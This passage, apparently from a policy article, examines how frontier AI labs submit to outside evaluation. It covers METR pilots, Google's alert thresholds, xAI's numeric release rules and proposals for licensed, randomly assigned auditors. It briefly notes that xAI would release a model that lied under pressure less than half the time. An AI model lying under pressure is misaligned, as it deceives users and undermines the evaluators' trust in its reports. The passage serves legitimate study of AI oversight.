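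### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other labs have let evaluators in, but have given them less ongoing access than Anthropic promised METR. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a month-long pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR said that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR's website lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic as past partners in such pilots, but not xAI.

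Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers critical. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* quotes Google's 2025 statement that a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had "passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that a worrying score is fine. Staff may also find it easier to admit that a model has crossed an early-warning threshold than a critical one, since the immediate consequences are smaller. But Google's own staff still set the threshold and decide how to respond.

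According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI relies more on numerical test scores than most labs do. Its 2025 framework, for example, accepted a model for release if it lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A number leaves less room for wishful interpretation than a phrase like "acceptable risk", but it offers little protection if the company chooses one that is easy to meet.

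In 2025, xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which includes provisions on outside evaluation. Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused. Meta must still follow the AI Act, so it would have to show the European Commission in some other way that it assesses serious risks adequately.

### Proposals for stronger separation

All these arrangements depend on labs agreeing to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for laws requiring the leading labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself.

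A legal requirement would address Gyges' objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, but it would not make evaluators independent if each lab could still choose its own evaluators. The waiting period might help with sincere bias, because evaluators could challenge a lab's estimate before the company had committed to the next model. But staff who expected to launch when the wait ended might treat the review as a formality.

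Governments could also license evaluators. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete for their business. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Licensing can exclude unqualified evaluators and let the government punish those who are too lenient. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would not have required evaluators to be licensed.

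Licensing would do little if companies could choose the most lenient evaluator. Gujarat's auditors were required to have certificates, but they still made up pollution readings. A regulator could copy the reform tested there by assigning licensed evaluators at random and paying them from a levy on the labs. If five labs had average annual revenue of $20 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's recent funding commitments. Finding enough experts with no ties to the labs would probably be harder than raising the money.

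Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. Higher levels require deeper access and more verification, and at the fourth, auditors check continuously and can detect deliberate deception by the company. Brundage and his co-authors recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

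Such labels would help readers distinguish METR's review of a single document from its 11 weeks of interviews and internal data, though both carry its name. They would also show when a favorable review rests on facts that only the company has checked. But the levels mostly describe how well auditors can verify a claim. In a highly rated audit, the auditors could confirm every test result in a risk report and still accept a biased interpretation of those results.
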